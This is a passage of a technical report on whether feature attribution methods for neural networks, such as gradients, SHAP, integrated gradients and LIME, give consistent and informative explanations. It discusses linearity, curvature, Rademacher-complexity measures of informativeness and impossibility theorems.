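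Their score, however, compares only the directions in which a layer's output moves, not the input directions that cause the movement. Suppose the Jacobian is $uv_1^\top$ at one input and $uv_2^\top$ at another, where $u$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are unit vectors and $v_1$ is orthogonal to $v_2$. The score is 1, a perfect match. But the gradient of the output along $u$ is $v_1$ at the first input and $v_2$ at the second, so a gradient-based attribution would change completely.

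Larger models may be easier to approximate in some respects. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, added vectors at different layers of GPT-2 models and measured how far the final output shifted. Within a given context, a linear model with 32 dimensions reproduced almost perfectly how the shift varied across the layers of GPT-2 Large. For a fixed number of dimensions, the match improved with model size. But the largest GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and a linear model that matches the pattern across layers may still give wrong scores for individual words.

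*LAMP* (2025) instead fits linear surrogates to a language model's decisions without using its internals. It estimates the curvature around each input and discards samples beyond the distance at which a linear fit should work best. This distance shrinks as curvature grows. A good fit is therefore partly due to the choice of neighbourhood, and provides little information about linearity over the longer distances that other attribution methods use.

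### Agreement and stability of word scores

Attribution methods give conflicting explanations of language models, as they do of other networks. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined six methods on two BERT-family transformers that classify text rather than generate it. Even on artificial sequences of full stops and commas, the methods differed in which symbols and positions they tended to score higher. The paper treats these biases as a possible cause of disagreement between methods, but does not relate them to curvature.

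Explanations of models that generate text can also conflict because they answer different questions. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) considers a model that has written "Le chien est" and now adds "noir". The three earlier words help to predict "noir", so they deserve credit if the question is why the model chose that token next, but perhaps not if the question is how the user's prompt led to the answer. The same attribution method gives different scores for the two questions, and would do so even in a linear model.

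Stability is also harder to define for text than for images. Adding noise to an embedding produces a vector that matches no word, while a paraphrase can keep the meaning but move the embeddings a long way. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) used both kinds of change to test explanations of Phi-3 Medium. It measured how much each token's score varied under noise, and compared the rankings of matching words in active and passive versions of a sentence. The paper's own method, which uses second derivatives, did best on both tests. But the noise test uses the standard deviation of the scores, so a method with smaller scores would look more stable unless all the scores were on the same scale. All the methods also explained the same model, so the comparison cannot show whether a more linear model would have more stable explanations.

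No study appears to have directly tested the link between linearity and consistent word scores in large language models. Such a test would have to measure, on the same prompts, how far the logit departs from a linear function over the embeddings that each method uses, and how well the methods agree or how much their scores change under small edits. The patching experiments come closest, but they concern internal components and compare two methods whose disagreement is, by definition, nonlinearity. Jukić and colleagues compared methods that score words but did not measure linearity.

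## What a consistent explanation does and does not tell you about the network

Suppose one attribution method gives demand a score of 4 and the transfer a score of −3 for every half-hour and every network, and a second method always gives 8 and −6. Both are perfectly stable, and they agree perfectly on ranks and signs, but neither uses the network at all. A method like this that always ranked the real features first would also pass the random-feature test that Schwarzschild and colleagues applied to PEAR.

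An explanation can give the same scores at every input and still depend on the network. The gradient of a linear network, for example, is the same at every input, but a different network would have a different gradient.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes a test that needs only one network and checks whether inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. The paper calls this "consistency", a word this report uses for agreement and stability. For a classifier that predicts UP half the time, the constant method scores 0.5, where 1 is perfect. The gradient of a linear classifier also scores 0.5, while an "explanation" that repeats the prediction scores 1. SHAP also scores 1, because its values add up to the output minus a constant.

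### Informative explanations

Günther and colleagues (2025) compare what someone knows about a network before and after receiving an explanation. They start from a class of functions that the network might be. Once the recipient knows the prediction at an input $x_0$, only the functions with that value there remain. The explanation then narrows these down to the functions that would have received the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this smaller set is also less complex than the previous one.

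They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Draw $n$ random inputs, toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and find the function in the set whose outputs match the labels best. The Rademacher complexity of the set $\mathcal{F}$ is the average quality of this match:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, g(x_i)$$

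where $\sigma_i$ is the label of input $x_i$. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1. A set with only one function has a complexity of 0, because the labels are random. For $n = 1$, the complexity is half the average gap between the highest and lowest outputs that the set allows at a random input, so it measures how uncertain the output remains elsewhere.

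Neither the constant method nor repeating the prediction rules out any more functions. An explanation can rule out some functions and still be uninformative. A decision tree has a gradient of zero everywhere except at its splits, so learning that the gradient is zero at $x_0$ rules out only the trees with a split exactly there. The remaining trees can fit random labels as well as the full set could.

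### What a gradient leaves open

These three functions have the same value and slope at $x = 0$ but differ from one another at every other point:

| Function | Value at 0 | Slope at 0 | Value at 0.5 | Largest second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $\sin(100x)/100$ | 0 | 1 | −0.003 | 100 |
| $\sin(100x)/50 - x$ | 0 | 1 | −0.505 | 200 |

Someone who knows only the value and slope at 0 cannot tell whether the function is higher or lower at 0.5.

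Proposition 4 of Günther and colleagues generalises this to all differentiable functions with values from −1 to 1 on a closed and bounded set of inputs. If the data can fall anywhere in this set and $x_0$ is not on its edge, the gradient at $x_0$ is uninformative for every $n$. The proof starts with $n$ random inputs. With probability 1, none of them is exactly $x_0$, so some small ball around $x_0$ contains none of them. Any function that has the right value at $x_0$ and fits the random labels can be changed inside this ball so that it equals the network's function near $x_0$ and joins smoothly to the original function farther out. The changed function has the network's gradient at $x_0$ and fits the labels exactly as well as before, so learning the gradient has not reduced the complexity.

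The proposition applies to every network in the class, including linear ones. Even if a network is exactly linear, its gradient is uninformative to a recipient who knows that the network is differentiable but not that it is linear.

Knowing that the network is close to a linear function is also not enough. The third function in the table never differs from $-x$ by more than 0.02, yet its slope at 0 has the wrong sign. A line fitted to it between −1 and 1 still has a slope of about −1, with an $R^2$ above 0.999. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative over all differentiable functions within a fixed distance of some linear function.

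Methods that evaluate the network further from the input can have the same problem. In an additive model, the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, so occlusion and Shapley values with the same baseline agree exactly. But SHAP is uninformative over the class of all additive models built from decision trees of unlimited depth. Apart from the average output, its values at $x_0$ depend only on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with $x_0$, and a random input has zero probability of doing so. The two methods can therefore agree exactly and still be uninformative in this sense.

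### Limiting the curvature

Proposition 6 restricts the class to functions whose gradient has a limited length and changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. Over this class, gradients are informative. If the gradient at $x_0$ is not zero, every function that shares it must at first rise in its direction, because limited curvature cannot reverse the slope immediately. All these functions therefore exceed their value at $x_0$ throughout the same cone of nearby inputs. With some probability, all the random inputs fall inside this cone and have the label −1. A function with the opposite gradient then fits better than any function with the right one. Learning the gradient rules out that function, which lowers the complexity of the class. A similar argument covers a gradient of zero.

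The proposition shows that the complexity falls, but not by how much. A simple case gives an idea. Let the inputs be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let no function have a slope above 1 in size. Suppose that the value at $x_0 = 0$ is 0. The output at $x$ can then be anything from $-|x|$ to $|x|$, and the complexity for $n = 1$ is 0.5. If the recipient learns that the slope at 0 is also 0, the complexity becomes:

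| Limit on the second derivative, $\beta$ | Complexity after the explanation |
|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.495 |
| None | 0.5 |

The last row shows that limiting the gradient alone is not enough. Any finite $\beta$ makes the gradient informative, but at $\beta = 100$ the gradient removes only 1% of the complexity. It is much more useful close to the input. At $x = 0.001$, the same limit confines the output to within 0.00005 of zero, rather than 0.001.

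Günther and colleagues do not settle how low curvature must be for practical use. The low-curvature networks of Srinivas and colleagues had average normalised curvatures of 25 to 70 on CIFAR-100, where two different photographs typically lie many units apart. Even if curvature never exceeded these averages, the gradient at one photograph would constrain the network's output mainly for slightly altered copies of that photograph, not for other photographs.

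*The Query Channel* (2026) treats a LIME or Kernel SHAP explanation as a message, and each query to the network as one use of a channel that can carry only limited information. If the explanation requires more information than the queries can supply, the chance of recovering it exactly falls to zero. Curvature reduces the information each query supplies, and can prevent exact recovery of detailed explanations.

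### Attaching a guarantee to the explanation

The provider can add information to the explanation instead of restricting the class. In Proposition 9, the recipient knows only that the gradient has a limited length. The provider reports the gradient with a radius $r$ and a rate $\delta$, and guarantees that the gradient changes by at most $\delta$ per unit of distance within $r$ of the input. This explanation is informative because, with some probability, all the random inputs fall within $r$ of the input, where the argument for limited curvature applies.

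Stability is useful only if the provider reports it and the scores depend on the network. A method that gives the same scores for every input could be guaranteed stable within any radius, but it would still be useless because that guarantee would hold for every network.

For a ReLU network, the provider could report the boundaries of the linear region around the input. But in the ordinary MNIST network of Lee and colleagues, each guarantee would cover only one of the 10,000 test images.

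Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, apply this idea by proposing that scores come with an explanation card, which gives the region where they hold and states plainly what the recipient may conclude. For SHAP, the card can guarantee that each feature's score changes by no more than a stated tolerance within the region. Because the scores and the average output add up to the prediction, the prediction can change by no more than the sum of the tolerances. With this guarantee, SHAP is informative if the tolerances are small enough and the region has a positive probability.

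Even stable SHAP values can be misleading. In one example from the paper, a model predicts a patient's risk of heart disease. Among similar patients, the SHAP value of age rises with age, but when the researchers raised this patient's age and kept everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell. A doctor relying on the SHAP values might wrongly conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk if they were older. Changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and a plot of the SHAP values for age does not show this.

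The doctor's reading is valid for additive models, even strongly curved ones, because each score then depends only on its own feature. The 2026 paper extends this to approximately additive models. Suppose that, within the region, the variance in each score that its own feature does not explain is at most $\varepsilon$ on average. Some additive model then approximates the original with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features. For the seven electricity features, the bound is $49\varepsilon$.

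The card shows whether a doctor can interpret a particular patient's age scores as the effect of age. It takes the 50 nearest patients, varies the age of every patient in their region, and plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the band between them is wide, the doctor should not interpret the scores this way.

People who receive an explanation may be unable to check whether its guarantee is true. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as a region plus a simple function, and argues that the explanation is trustworthy only if the function matches the model across the region. If the region is small, an auditor who sees a sample of decisions may find no other case inside it to compare.

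### Right near the input, wrong about the direction

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a feature's score can answer a specific question, such as whether raising the feature slightly would raise the output. Its main theorem covers methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and integrated gradients have. First, the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. Second, when the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score is the one its function would receive alone.

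The theorem requires the baseline to have some probability outside the neighbourhood in question, which is true of an all-zero baseline for most inputs. It also requires a class of models rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Large enough ReLU networks can do this.

To illustrate the argument with one feature, suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the neighbourhood is the interval from 0.8 to 1.2. In this interval, model A equals $x$ and model B equals $2 - x$, so both have an output of 1 at the input. Each model also has an output of 1 at the baseline and follows a straight line from there to its value at 0.8. Every method with the two properties gives both models a score of 0, although A rises at the input and B falls.

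The same construction can produce any score. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that no rule based on the score can reliably distinguish a rise from a fall. In the worst case, a rule's probabilities of correctly recognising a rise and a fall add up to at most 1, the same total as for a coin toss.

Sarpong and Commey cite this result as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. In the construction, however, all the methods covered by the theorem, including SHAP and integrated gradients, give exactly the same score and are still unhelpful.

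The theorem still applies if the network is linear only in the neighbourhood the question is about. Models A and B are both exactly linear there. Limiting the slope does not help either, since it never exceeds 1 in either model. To avoid the theorem, the network has to be close to linear all the way to the baseline. For integrated gradients, a feature's score divided by its distance from the baseline is the average slope along the line. By the earlier bound, this average differs from the slope at the input by at most $\tfrac12H\|x-b\|$, where $H$ is the largest Hessian norm on the line. If the absolute value of the average slope is larger than this bound, the slope at the input has the same sign as the average.

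Bilodeau and colleagues also state that the plain gradient can reliably detect whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature. Their proposition does not hold as printed, because it uses the same small distance for every differentiable model, and for any such distance, some function is flat at the input but rises steeply within that distance. The result holds if all the models share a limit on curvature, the same condition that makes gradients informative in Proposition 6.

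Bilodeau and colleagues then tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution correctly predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME often did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing on the image datasets. The researchers suspect that the tabular networks were simpler, though they did not measure linearity.

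The poor results for SHAP and integrated gradients are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test used the score itself to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, without dividing it by the feature's distance from the baseline. On an exactly linear network, the score is $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, which has the opposite sign to $w_i$ whenever the feature is below its baseline. With the average as the baseline, this happens about half the time. This sign error may also explain why integrated gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, since no feature in the data is below its minimum. The theorem is unaffected because it covers every way of using the score.

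### Do these limits matter in practice?

One objection is that a local explanation only has to account for a single decision, not help anyone reconstruct the network. Günther and colleagues reply that every practical method also evaluates the network at other inputs, so its scores reflect the network's behaviour there too. They add that their negative results apply to honest developers debugging their own models, and that uninformative explanations remain uninformative however many are collected.

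This is too pessimistic about debugging. Gradients at many random inputs can show how often the network is most sensitive to demand, even if each one reveals little about the gradients at nearby inputs. Judged over all differentiable functions, a test of a network's accuracy on 10,000 new images would also be uninformative, because a function can match any finite number of outputs and still do anything elsewhere. But the test is strong evidence about average accuracy, because the images are a random sample.

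Engineers can also follow up an explanation by changing a feature and running the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct tests and estimate that about 20,000 evaluations can show, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a group of ten features affects the output of a model whose slope is at most 1. An explanation only has to suggest promising experiments here. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* makes a broader case against "explainability perfectionism", the view that people should not rely on these methods until researchers have settled exactly what they measure. That argument is reasonable for an engineer, but a loan applicant who receives a single explanation and cannot query the model has no way to follow it up.

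Another objection is that training may never produce the strange functions in these proofs. This is plausible, and under the definition of informativeness, the same gradient can become informative when the class of possible functions is narrower. But someone has to establish that trained networks belong to the narrower class. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that post hoc attributions can succeed in principle, but that standard training optimises prediction and does not guarantee the conditions they need. The objection is also weaker for ordinary image classifiers, whose gradients can change greatly between images that look identical. It is stronger for small tabular networks, whose gradients often predicted the effects of small changes well.

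You can know that a network is linear and still not know which features matter for the task. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof requires only that some equally good models use the features differently, which can happen with linear models too.

Disagreement between methods with the same baseline can reveal nonlinearity, but agreement is weaker evidence of linearity. With two or more features, the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion evaluate the network only on a line and at a few separate points. Random inputs practically never fall there, so by the argument for Proposition 4, agreement is uninformative when the network could be any differentiable function.

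The check is more useful when curvature is limited, especially between methods that use different neighbourhoods. SHAP and integrated gradients both give models A and B a score of 0, so comparing them does not reveal the problem. The gradient is 1 for A and −1 for B, so comparing it with integrated gradients does. PEAR trains networks to make the gradient and integrated gradients agree. Their agreement after training is weaker evidence of linearity, because the network may have learned to pass the check without being linear.
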